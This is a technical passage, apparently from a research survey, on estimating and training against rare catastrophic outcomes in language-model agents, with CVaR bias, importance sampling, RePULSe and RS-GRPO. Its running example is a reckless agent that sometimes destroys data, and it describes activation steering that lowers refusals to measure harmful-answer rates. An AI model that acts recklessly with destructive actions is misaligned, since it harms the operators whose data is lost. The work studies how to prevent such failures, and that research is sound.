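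Estimates of the mean return are still unbiased, because groups with and without a data loss average out over a training run. CVaR estimates are biased because the threshold is also estimated from each group, and the errors in thresholds from groups without a data loss don't average out.

Groups without disasters may still update the policy. Plyusov and colleagues derived the probability that a group has mixed rewards but misses a rare kind of correct answer, and the same argument works for a rare kind of failure. Suppose an agent succeeds in 88% of episodes, leaves the task unfinished in 10% and loses data in 2%. A group of $n$ has mixed results but no data loss with probability

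$$0.98^n - 0.88^n - 0.10^n,$$

which is 0.18 for two rollouts, 0.49 for eight, 0.59 for sixteen and 0.27 for 64. Small groups often have uniform results and so produce no update, while large ones usually include the disaster. At the sizes in between, about half the groups train the agent to finish more tasks with no evidence of what that may cost. If the reckless way of working is also the one that rarely leaves a task unfinished, those updates favour it.

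Plyusov and colleagues observed this kind of effect for rare correct answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, groups of eight gave better single-attempt accuracy than groups of two but a lower chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts.

### Why the plug-in estimate is too optimistic

The plug-in estimate of CVaR applies the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula to the sampled returns:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha = \max_\eta\Big\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n(\eta-R_i)_+\Big\}.$$

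For any fixed $\eta$, the expression in braces is an unbiased estimate of its true value. The maximum is at least as large as the expression at the true VaR, $\nu$. Taking averages over many groups gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha\big] \;\geq\; \nu-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\nu-R)_+\big] = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha.$$

The CVaR estimate from a sampled group is never too low on average, for any return distribution and any group size, because its threshold is chosen to maximize the estimate on those same sampled returns. CVaR is a maximum of functions that are linear in the probabilities of the returns, so it is convex in the distribution. The sampled distribution equals the true one on average, so by Jensen's inequality its CVaR is on average at least as high as the true CVaR.

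The table shows this calculation for the reckless policy at $\alpha=0.05$. The last column compares the average of the gradient estimate $\hat g$ with the true gradient.

| Group size | Chance of no data loss | Average plug-in CVaR | Average gradient, share of the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.85 | −0.64 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.72 | −2.04 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.52 | −2.83 | 53% |
| 64 | 0.27 | −3.25 | 87% |
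| 128 | 0.08 | −3.37 | 96% |
| Unlimited | 0 | −3.40 | 100% |

With about 64 rollouts, the value estimate is tolerable, and the gradient estimate points in the right direction but is weaker. With 16 or fewer, the gradient estimate vanishes.

General bounds are less informative at these sizes. Tamar and colleagues proved that the bias of the gradient estimate shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$, and *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) gives the same rate. The proof requires a continuous return distribution with positive density at the VaR, but a checker with a few possible scores gives discrete returns. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) proves that the gap in the value is at most of order $B\min\{1,(\alpha n)^{-1/2}\}$ when the returns span a range of width $B$. With eight rollouts at $\alpha=0.05$,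 this expression equals $B$, which is 11 in this example, while the actual gap is 2.76.

However, Levy and colleagues also found that the gap became negligible in practice with batches as small as ten. They trained linear image classifiers to do well on the hardest examples. Losses in such a task probably vary gradually from image to image, so the worst of ten is a fair guide to the worst few percent. In the data-loss case, the other 98% of returns are exactly 1, so a group with no data loss gives no indication of how bad the worst outcomes are. With ten rollouts, the average plug-in CVaR of the reckless policy is −1.01, still far from the true value of −3.4.

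In theory, enlarging the sample as training proceeds can remove the bias. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) notes that the bias won't vanish if the batch size stays constant. Tamar and colleagues point out that the growth may be very slow, for example $(\log i)^4$ rollouts at step $i$. But that growth is slow only asymptotically. It already requires about 2,300 rollouts at step 1,000, and a language-model trainer who wants the CVaR of each prompt would need that many per prompt.

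### The group size sets the objective

With eight rollouts, the worst 5% of the sample is 0.4 of a rollout, so the plug-in CVaR is the group minimum. The expected value of this minimum is by definition the worst-of-8 measure. Maximising the group minimum with a valid gradient is therefore unbiased training on the worst-of-8 objective, whatever value of $\alpha$ is configured.

The marginal contributions of the rollouts give such a gradient. Only the lowest rollout gets a nonzero weight, equal to its return minus the second-lowest return. For the reckless policy, the average gradient is about 35% as strong as the true CVaR gradient, whereas the sample formula of Tamar and colleagues gives zero from the same eight rollouts. The worst-of-$k$ estimator is therefore a better choice than the CVaR formula for training with small groups.

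The group minimum is the plug-in estimate of CVaR at level $1/n$, and that estimate is too high on average. The new worst-of-$n$ objective is therefore never stricter than CVaR at that level, which is 0.125 for a group of eight. With eight samples, it can weight an outcome at most 8 times as heavily as the mean does, compared with up to 20 times for CVaR at 0.05.

The milder measure is often good enough, and here it still ranks the careful policy, at 0.70, above the reckless one. But if the reckless policy lost data in only one episode out of 400, its CVaR at 0.05 would be 0.45, below the careful policy's 0.70, while its worst-of-8 value would be 0.78. Training on groups of eight would then favour the reckless policy, although an operator who asked for CVaR at 0.05 would want the careful one. With groups of 16, the reckless policy's value falls to 0.57 and the careful policy ranks higher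 again.

### Rare, large updates

Even an unbiased tail gradient is very noisy. Under the worst-of-8 objective, 86% of the reckless policy's groups produce no update. In the rest, one rollout gets a weight of −11, eight times its weight in RLOO's average over the group.

In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) measure this kind of noise by the relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. For CVaR it scales as $1/(\alpha n)$, so a tail one-fifth as large needs five times as many rollouts for the same relative precision. They also trained agents on three simulated control tasks where the total cost was allowed to exceed a limit in at most 2% of episodes. A method that constrains CVaR with a distributional critic met this target in 0%, 87% and 53% of its runs on the three tasks. Enforcing the constraint exactly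 would have guaranteed the target, because a CVaR constraint is stricter than the limit on the probability. Errors in the critic may have contributed to the failures, along with noise in the tail.

Tangri and Calliess use the mean and variance of the cost instead of its tail. Estimates of these are much less noisy when most episodes have some cost. If data loss is the only cost, the variance, like the tail, depends entirely on the rare episodes that lose data, so this advantage disappears.

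Averaging over many steps would remove the noise if every update kept its full size, but trainers cap the length of the gradient. For example, if a model acts recklessly half the time and each step uses worst-of-4 advantages from one group of eight, the reckless rollouts' advantages add up to +0.034 in a typical group without a data loss and −6.1 in a group with one. Only 7.7% of groups contain a data loss, but their steps are so much larger that, without a cap, the average step makes the model more careful. If a cap makes all steps equally long, the steps from the other 92.3% of groups outweigh them and the model becomes more reckless. The cap has to be about 12 times the length of an ordinary step before the average step makes the model more careful.

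This depends on how common the hazard is in a batch. With ten such groups per step, 55% of steps contain a data loss, and a cap at the ordinary length no longer reverses the direction. The danger is greatest when only a few prompts in a large, varied training set can lead to disaster.

PPO's clipping of probability ratios also limits the response. With a band from 0.8 to 1.2, the incentive to make a token less likely ends once its probability has fallen by 20%, whether the advantage was −2.65 or −1,000. A disaster that appears in one group out of seven can therefore have only a modest effect each time. The Adam optimiser, which most trainers use, limits the response further. It divides each parameter's step by a running average of its recent gradient sizes, so one huge gradient also shrinks the steps that follow.

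Filters that discard groups with identical rewards mostly affect prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. The formula in *DRIFT* (2026) gives a group of eight an 83% chance of mixed results at a success rate of 0.8, 57% at 0.9, and 15% for the reckless policy. Discarding the uniform groups doesn't change the direction of RLOO's expected update, but it can do harm when the loss has other terms. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that masking these groups raised GRPO's final error from 6.3% to 29.7% in one experiment. The loss in that experiment also penalised moving away from the policy that had generated the rollouts, so the uniform groups helped limit how far the policy moved during repeated passes over the same data.

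Filtering also distorts any risk estimate a trainer computes afterward. In the reckless policy's mixed groups, 13.4% of rollouts lost data, compared with 2% of all its rollouts. The CVaR at 0.05 of the filtered returns is −10, so a trainer who set the threshold from them would overestimate the risk, whereas the plug-in estimate from an unfiltered group underestimates it. Running estimates of a quantile or failure rate should therefore use the unfiltered returns.

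## Ways to see rare bad outcomes more often

A trainer needs about 3,000 ordinary rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a thousand episodes, and few can run that many for every prompt. The alternative is to learn more about the tail from fewer rollouts. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, but have tried only some of them with language models, and mostly for evaluation.

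### Sampling from a worse model

Importance sampling draws responses from a model that fails more often, the proposal, and corrects for the difference. Let $\pi$ be the model of interest, $q$ the proposal, and $h(y)$ equal to 1 if response $y$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,h(y) = \sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,h(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[w(y)\,h(y)\big], \qquad w(y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}.$$

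The average of $w(y)h(y)$ over responses from the proposal is therefore an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the model can.

Suppose the reckless policy loses data in 2% of its episodes, and a proposal loses data in 50% but otherwise behaves the same. Each data loss then has a weight of 0.02/0.50 = 0.04, and each success has a weight of 0.98/0.50 = 1.96.

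| With eight rollouts | From the reckless policy | From the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing no data loss | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Standard error of the failure rate | 0.05 | 0.007 |
| Standard error of CVaR at 0.05, with the correct threshold | 10.9 | 1.6 |

The same weights work in a policy gradient. In the CVaR gradient for the reckless policy, a data loss counts as −11 (before division by $\alpha$) and appears in 15% of groups of eight. With rollouts from the proposal, data losses appear in 99.6% of groups and each counts as 0.04 × (−11) = −0.44. The expected gradient is the same, but it is spread over many small updates instead of a few large ones, so a cap on the gradient's length would shrink it much less.

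The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in proportion to their probability under $\pi$. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single sample would give it exactly. Nobody can sample from that distribution directly, but *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) approximates it by activation steering, which shifts a model's behaviour by changing its internal activations. The method takes the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and partly removes that direction so that the model refuses less often.

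In tests of five open models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. With importance sampling, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in ten thousand. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful answer.

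The evidence is weakest for the rarest answers. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples, which miss a one-in-ten-thousand answer about 37% of the time. They also excluded requests for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, and the two methods' estimates may differ most on those requests. Their method requires access to the model's weights, and they used it only to evaluate fixed models on single-turn requests.

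A proposal can also miss a kind of failure. Suppose the reckless policy loses data to a bad delete command with probability 0.01 and to a bad migration script with the same probability. A proposal that produces the first failure in half of its episodes and the second in one out of a thousand will produce no migration failure in about 90% of samples of 100 episodes. The estimate is then close to 0.01, half the true rate, and the sample contains no evidence of the error. In the remaining samples, each migration failure has a weight of 10 and adds 0.1 to the estimate. The estimate is unbiased because these rare overestimates offset the frequent underestimates.

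### Why long responses are harder

The weight of a response is the product of one probability ratio per token, so small differences between the models compound. Suppose each ratio is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average weight is 1 for any length, but its variance after $T$ tokens is $1.01^T - 1$, which is 1.7 for 100 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000. The typical weight at 1,000 tokens is 0.007, because a few responses with very large weights account for most of the average. A modest sample will probably contain none of them, so the estimated failure rate will usually be too low.

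Angell and colleagues reduce the variance in two ways. They mix some of the original model's probabilities into the proposal at each token, which limits how large any ratio can get. They also generate only the first part of the response with the steered model and the rest with the original model, where every ratio is 1. The second method works well for refusals, which are usually clear from the opening words, but less well for agents, because an agent that deletes a database in its tenth turn may need steering at that turn.

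For conversations with several turns, Angell and colleagues suggest multiplying the ratios of all the model's responses and simulating the user, but leave this to future work. The probabilities of tool outputs would cancel from the weight if both models used the same tools, just as they drop out of the policy gradient. The product over the model's own tokens would still get longer with every turn.

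### Training a proposal alongside the policy

Steering works for a fixed model, but a policy in training keeps changing, and a proposal that finds its failures early on may find few later. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, therefore train a second model as the proposal while the policy learns. In their method, RePULSe, the proposal learns to imitate a tilted version of the current policy,

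$$\sigma(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta R(x,y)}, \qquad \beta<0,$$

which favours responses that have low rewards but are still fairly likely. For the reckless policy at $\beta=-0.5$, 83% of the tilted distribution consists of data losses. The trainer samples from the proposal, reweights the samples to match $\sigma$ more closely, and lowers their log-probability under the policy. An RLOO update on ordinary rollouts keeps the average reward high.

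The gradient of entropic risk is $\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\sigma}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$, so for negative $\beta$, this extra step increases entropic risk (defined here so that higher values are better) by lowering the log-probability of samples from $\sigma$. Apart from errors in the proposal and the weights, RePULSe therefore maximises the mean return plus a multiple of entropic risk. The learned proposal samples the rare responses that contribute most to the exponential moment and that a small group usually misses.

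In a toy experiment, a small model completed one prompt with at most two tokens, so Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of an offensive completion. PPO and RLOO reduced this probability quickly at first but made little further progress once offensive samples became rare. RePULSe kept reducing it, with almost the same average reward.

They then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, with responses of up to 20 and 100 tokens respectively. RePULSe reached a better trade-off between average return and bad outputs, at least where bad outputs were already rare. Among other methods, it beat a version that sampled from the policy instead of a learned proposal, so learning the proposal seems to matter. However, an output counted as bad if it scored below a threshold on the reward model used in training, so part of the gain may be specific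 to that reward model.

Each step requires a second set of samples, so RePULSe makes half as many policy updates as the baselines for the same number of samples. This did little harm in the main experiments because training had nearly converged. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model, the policy was still improving, and RePULSe fell far behind the baselines. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a capable proposal could do harm if someone stole or leaked it. If the model were an agent, the proposal would have to run in a sandbox because it would learn to destroy data.

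### Spending samples where they affect the tail

Most of an agent's rollouts repeat harmless steps before they reach one that matters. An evaluator who can restart the task from a chosen point can skip those steps. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) does this by sampling single steps from chosen states to estimate a fixed policy's CVaR.

Each state-action pair $g$ has an influence scale $\sigma_g$, which measures how much one sampled outcome from that pair typically moves the CVaR estimate. With $n_g$ samples from each pair, the expected squared error is approximately $\sum_g \sigma_g^2/n_g$. For a fixed total number of samples, this error is lowest when $n_g$ is proportional to $\sigma_g$. If two pairs have scales of 1 and 3, splitting $N$ samples equally gives an error of $20/N$, while taking three quarters of them from the second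 pair reduces it to $16/N$.

The scales are unknown at first, so Tail-Influence Sampling (TIS) uses some of its samples for a pilot. It fits a categorical return distribution to the pilot data, estimates the scales, and allocates the remaining samples accordingly. In an artificial problem with ten pairs, TIS had about a fifth of the squared error of equal allocation when only one pair affected the tail. When all ten affected it equally, TIS had more than four times the squared error of equal allocation, because the pilot used up samples and its noise distorted the allocation.

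A small pilot can also miss the rare outcome that matters, and TIS then assigns almost no further samples to it. To guard against this, an anchored version averages the TIS allocation with one based on how often the policy visits each pair. Bourigault and colleagues tested both on workflows in which a language model answers a multiple-choice question and then repeatedly reviews its answer. With six calls per workflow, plain TIS was worse than equal allocation for two of six models at the largest budget, while the anchored version cut the error by more than 90% for all six. On financial questions with six calls, the anchored version's error for Phi-4-mini was 0.29 to 0.64 times that of complete rollouts, but complete rollouts were better on three-call workflows with Qwen3-4B.

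Bourigault and colleagues also prove a result that applies directly to the reckless policy. If returns below the maximum $z_{\max}$ occur with a total probability of less than $\alpha$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Z]-(1-\alpha)\,z_{\max}}{\alpha}.$$

For the reckless policy at $\alpha=0.05$ this is $(0.78-0.95)/0.05=-3.4$. CVaR then moves exactly with the mean, so an allocation designed for the tail has no advantage over one designed for the mean. The formula also explains why an exact CVaR gradient makes a model more reckless when the model acts carefully in fewer than about 3% of episodes. The model's return is then below 1 in fewer than 5% of episodes, so the CVaR gradient is 20 times the gradient of the mean.

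In the multiple-choice workflows, each prompt contained only the question, the latest answer and the model's stated confidence, so the same 91 prompts recurred and every sample was useful at several stages. An ordinary agent's prefix grows with each turn and rarely recurs. Restarting an agent also requires a snapshot of every database it has changed. Bourigault and colleagues used TIS only for evaluation, and their language-model tests replayed recorded response distributions. In training, the influence scales would change with the policy, so the trainer would have to keep repeating the pilot.

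### Learning from the discarded rollouts

The CVaR gradient leaves out every rollout above the threshold, including successful ones the policy could learn from. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They also address the shortage of bad outcomes by sampling dangerous scenarios more often. Luo and Delage point out that this requires at least partial control of the environment's randomness.

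A simulator with adjustable tool faults, such as Sakib's, offers that control. Suppose a tool call fails 1% of the time in deployment and the trainer raises this to 10%. An episode with ten calls then contains a fault 65% of the time instead of about 10%. Its importance weight is $1.1^{10}=2.6$ with no faults and 0.24 with one. These weights are far more manageable than a product over thousands of tokens, but raising the fault rate helps only with disasters that start with a tool fault, not those that come from the model's own sampling. Greenberg and colleagues worked on control tasks, not language models.

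Luo and Delage learn from good rollouts as well as bad ones. CVaR is the average of the quantiles up to level $\alpha$, so they combine the usual CVaR gradient with a signal from a quantile critic, which learns from every step of every rollout. Each episode starts with a level drawn at random between 0 and $\alpha$, and the critic predicts the return at that quantile. After each step, the method subtracts the reward from the predicted return and finds the lowest quantile level at the next state whose predicted return is at least the remainder. It reinforces an action if the share of predicted outcomes below the current quantile is smaller than the current level.

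In one test, an agent could take a short path through a maze that crossed a square with a very noisy reward, or a longer path that avoided the square. With 20 episodes per update and $\alpha=0.1$, the CVaR gradient gives a non-zero weight to at most one episode, and an agent trained with this gradient alone never learned a reasonable policy. An agent trained with the combined method quickly learned to take the longer path. The combined method also had the highest CVaR in a simulated lunar landing.

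The hazard in these control tasks was easy to find. The noise in the maze followed a normal distribution, so about half of all visits to the square gave a worse reward than average. A critic trained on rollouts without data loss has no basis for predicting it, however efficiently it uses them. Luo and Delage also leave open whether the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point. Phasing out these updates would recover the guarantees of the ordinary CVaR gradient, but training would then depend again on the few rollouts in the tail.

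### Replacing the tail with the mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess avoid estimating the tail and instead bound it with Cantelli's inequality. For a return with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and any $\lambda>0$,

$$P(Z\leq\mu-\lambda)\;\leq\;\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\lambda^2}.$$

Their method maximises reward while keeping this kind of bound, applied to a separate cost, below a chosen probability. No other bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter for every distribution. For the reckless policy, with a mean of 0.78 and a variance of 2.37, the bound gives the following values.

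| Return at or below | True probability | Cantelli bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| −5 | 0.02 | 0.066 |
| −10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The bound is exact at −10, because no distribution with the same mean and variance puts more than 2% of its probability there. At 0, the bound is 40 times the true probability. Solving the inequality for the return at level $\alpha$ gives $\mu-\sigma\sqrt{1/\alpha-1}$, which is −5.9 at $\alpha=0.05$, while the CVaR is −3.4. The formula also gives −5.9 for the policy that usually returns 0.56 and occasionally 11.56, although that policy has no bad outcomes.

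Tangri and Calliess tested the method only on three control tasks, where this caution reduced reward. The method exceeded the cost limit in 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6% of episodes, all below the 2% allowed. In the first task, which used a simulated four-legged robot with a limited battery, the method's average reward was 81. A method with a CVaR constraint averaged 123 but exceeded the cost limit in 3.8% of episodes.

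Assuming a shape for the distribution would give a less cautious estimate of the violation rate, but that estimate could be disastrously low. The cost limit for the trained robot was typically about 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost. At that distance, the violation rate is at most 2.6% by Cantelli's inequality and would be about one in a billion under a normal distribution. The actual rate was about two million times the rate expected under a normal distribution.

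The estimated bound does not reflect a rare disaster that is absent from the sample. If all eight rollouts in a group return 1, the sample variance is zero and so is the estimated bound. A designer could also penalize warning signs that occur more often than the disaster, such as writing to a database without a backup. The estimates would be less noisy, but they would measure the risk of data loss only as far as the warning signs predict it.

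### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

Extreme-value theory requires an assumption only about the far end of a distribution. If the rescaled maximum of many independent draws has a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to the Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull family. An evaluator can fit one of these families to the largest values in a small sample and use the fit to predict the maximum of a much larger sample.

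Jones and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). According to Angell and colleagues, Jones's group extrapolated over queries, using a smaller evaluation set to predict the worst query in a deployment. Measuring each query's probability of a harmful output by ordinary sampling would have taken too much compute, so they used the model's probability of specific handwritten completions as a proxy.

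Angell and colleagues address the same problem using their importance-sampling estimates, without fitting an extreme-value distribution. If a fraction $F$ of queries have a harm probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is $1-F^n$. For example, if 1% of queries exceed it, the chance is 63% for 100 new queries. They estimated $F$ from 30% of a set of 7,725 paraphrased requests, and the predictions matched the other 70% well. The set contained 25 versions of each request, so if they split it by individual paraphrase, most of the "new" queries were rewordings of requests already used to estimate $F$.

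This estimate can't go beyond the worst query in the evaluation set. If one query in 2,317 exceeds some threshold, an evaluation set of 2,317 queries has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and the predicted chance of meeting one is then zero. But a deployment of 5,408 queries, the other 70% of the full set, has about a 90% chance of including at least one. Fitting an extreme-value distribution makes it possible to estimate the chance of outcomes worse than any observed, provided that the unseen tail continues the pattern of the observed one.

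Rare disasters often don't follow that pattern. Suppose an agent's successful episodes return between 0.9 and 1, depending on how many tool calls they use, and an episode with data loss returns −10. Extrapolating from 20 successes might predict a worst return slightly below 0.9, but never −10, because data loss has a different cause from extra tool calls. Harm probabilities are better suited to extrapolation than returns, since they can vary gradually from query to query. The forecast still fails if the queries in deployment come from a different population, or if users repeatedly rephrase a request until the model complies. Both applications to language models were evaluations of fixed models.

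### Remembering earlier steps

A trainer can also collect evidence over time. A 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 2% of rollouts requires 149 rollouts, or 19 visits to the same prompt with groups of eight. If each prompt appears once per pass through the training set, this takes 19 passes, and the policy may change completely in that time. The running estimates in RiskPO and HA-DW, both tested in language-model training, accumulate data faster because they combine many prompts, but they can't distinguish hard prompts from risky ones.

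Nearly identical prompts can carry very different risks. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each harmful request 25 times, without trying to make the wording adversarial. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, paraphrasing raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such changes, but the effect also appeared in ordinary sampling. With 100 samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests, and to 61% when each request was replaced with its most harmful paraphrase.

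Old data can even reverse the direction of training. Suppose a model that was almost always reckless now acts carefully half the time. The correct CVaR threshold at $\alpha=0.05$ has fallen to 0.70, but the estimate from a memory of mostly older rollouts is still 1. At that threshold the reckless policy scores higher than the careful one, so training makes the model more reckless.

Storing failed rollouts and training on them again has a similar problem. Each stored failure needs an importance weight, which is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. This weight is a product of token ratios, so it is unstable over long episodes. Without it, the trainer keeps suppressing failures that the policy no longer produces, while the stored set may lack newer kinds of failure. A limited test of RePULSe by Zhao and colleagues hints at this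 problem. The method performed worse when its proposal targeted outputs that were bad and likely under the original model instead of the current one.

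## Risk-sensitive training without a distributional critic

Several research groups have trained language models on risk-sensitive objectives using only sampled returns. The best-documented method is risk-seeking because it aims to help a model solve harder mathematics problems. The risk-averse methods mostly aim to reduce toxic or harmful text.

### The exponential advantage of RS-GRPO

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, maximise entropic risk with a small change to GRPO. The identity behind the ordinary policy gradient also gives

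$$\nabla\,\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big] = \frac{\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]}{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1\beta\,\frac{e^{\beta R}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

The weight in front of the log-probability gradient always averages $1/\beta$, so $1/\beta$ is a natural baseline to subtract. Replacing the remaining expectation with the group's average gives the advantage

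$$A_i = \frac1\beta\left(\frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\frac1n\sum_j e^{\beta R_j}}-1\right).$$

The resulting method, RS-GRPO, doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so its advantage approaches Dr. GRPO's as $\beta$ approaches zero. SoftmaxGRPO uses the same advantage as RS-GRPO, apart from the factor $1/\beta$.

The table shows these advantages for a group of eight with one data loss, four careful rollouts and three reckless successes.

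| Rollout | Return | Dr. GRPO | $\beta=2$ | $\beta=-0.3$ | $\beta=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost data (one) | −10 | −9.48 | −0.50 | −17.63 | −7.00 |
| Careful (four) | 0.70 | +1.23 | −0.08 | +2.49 | +1.00 |
| Reckless success (three) | 1 | +1.53 | +0.27 | +2.56 | +1.00 |

At $\beta=2$, the value Jiang and colleagues recommend, only the reckless successes get a positive advantage. The data loss gets an advantage of −0.50, and would get the same if its return were −1,000, because the exponential of a very low return is practically zero. Like best-of-$k$, this objective suits mathematics problems with a checker but not an agent with a live database.

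With 0/1 rewards, a positive $\beta$ shifts training towards hard prompts. The total size of a group's advantages is largest when its success rate is $1/(1+e^{\beta/2})$. This rate is 0.50 for the mean-reward objective, 0.27 at $\beta=2$ and 0.02 at $\beta=8$.

### Why seeking risk can help exploration

Jiang and colleagues argue that training on the mean reward mostly sharpens a pretrained model's already strong preferences for certain kinds of solution. They illustrate this with a bandit (a single-step decision problem) that has 100 actions, each with a fixed reward. The best action has a reward of 1.0, but the policy starts out concentrated on a different peak with a reward of 0.6. With 16 samples per update, policies trained with $\beta$ of 4 or more reached 1.0, while those trained on the mean or with a smaller $\beta$ got stuck at 0.6.

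A three-armed bandit shows how training on average reward can make the best action less likely. Suppose the arms give rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the policy chooses them with probabilities 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09. The average reward is 0.55, so the first two arms have advantages of +0.45 and +0.05. In a softmax policy with one parameter per arm, the expected update to each parameter is proportional to the arm's probability times its advantage. This product is 0.0045 for the best arm and 0.045 for the second, so the second arm's probability rises and the best arm's falls. Under the risk-sensitive objective with $\beta=4$, the advantages are +1.04 and +0.01, the products are 0.0104 and 0.0099, and the best arm's probability rises.

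Jiang and colleagues prove that the mean gradient can lower the probability of the best arm in this way whenever some arm's reward lies strictly between the best and the worst. They also prove that a large enough $\beta$ always raises it. Their proof uses the threshold

$$\beta \geq \frac1\Delta\log\frac{1}{\pi^*},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards and $\pi^*$ is the current probability of the best arm. Above this threshold, every other arm has a negative advantage. In the three-arm example the threshold is 11.5, although 4 was already enough.

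A third lemma shows that increasing $\beta$ eventually slows learning. The best arm's advantage can't exceed $(1/\pi^*-1)/\beta$, so once $\beta$ is large, the step shrinks as $\beta$ grows. In the example, raising $\beta$ from 20 to 40 roughly halves the best arm's gain. All three lemmas assume the exact gradient, whereas training on sampled groups only estimates it. If an arm has probability 0.01, a group of 16 samples includes it only about 15% of the time, and training can't reinforce it in the other groups, whatever the value of $\beta$.

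### Results on mathematics

Jiang and colleagues trained five models with 16 responses per problem and rewards of 0 or 1. The table gives pass@1 (single-attempt accuracy) and pass@32 for $\beta=2$, as percentages averaged over six benchmarks.

| Model | Training set | Before training | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepMath-103K | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
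| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepMath-103K | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO-17K | 4.9 / 28.7 | 24.5 / 40.0 | 26.4 / 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-12K | 4.9 / 28.7 | 23.7 / 41.8 | 24.8 / 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH-12K | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

RS-GRPO had a higher pass@32 than GRPO in every row, and usually a higher pass@1. Five of the six benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, so the smaller differences could be noise. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, GRPO reduced the pass@32 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 89.6% to 78.4%. RS-GRPO made the drop smaller but did not prevent it, with a pass@32 of 83.8%.

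Other methods that optimise pass@$k$ sometimes did better than RS-GRPO on repeated attempts. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepMath-103K, two of them reached a pass@32 of 51.0% and 49.8%, but their pass@1 was about two points below RS-GRPO's. Jiang and colleagues attribute RS-GRPO's better balance between pass@1 and pass@$k$ to its advantages, which stay non-zero on prompts that the model usually solves. Some pass@$k$ methods stop learning from such prompts.

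The gains came with some losses on easy problems. On five of the benchmarks, 8% of problems went from zero accuracy under GRPO to between 0 and 0.4 under RS-GRPO, and 3% went the other way. But 3% of problems went from always solved to sometimes failed, against 1% in the opposite direction. This is a good tradeoff for a mathematics model with a checker, but an operator who worries about rare failures on routine tasks would object to it.

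### What changes when beta is negative

Jiang and colleagues mention that a negative $\beta$ makes the objective risk-averse, but all their experiments used $\beta \geq 0$. With 0/1 rewards, changing the sign would only move the emphasis to easier prompts. At $\beta=-2$, for example, the total size of the advantages is largest at a success rate of 0.73. With graded returns, the group estimate has a serious flaw.

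The flaw comes from the denominator, which includes the response's own exponential. If one rollout loses data, its term makes up almost the whole sum, so its advantage can't fall below $-(n-1)/|\beta|$. For eight rollouts this limit is −7 at $\beta=-1$ and −3.5 at $\beta=-2$, so stronger risk aversion lowers the largest possible penalty. If the denominator were the true expectation and the model acted recklessly half the time, a data loss would get an advantage of −98.8 at $\beta=-1$.

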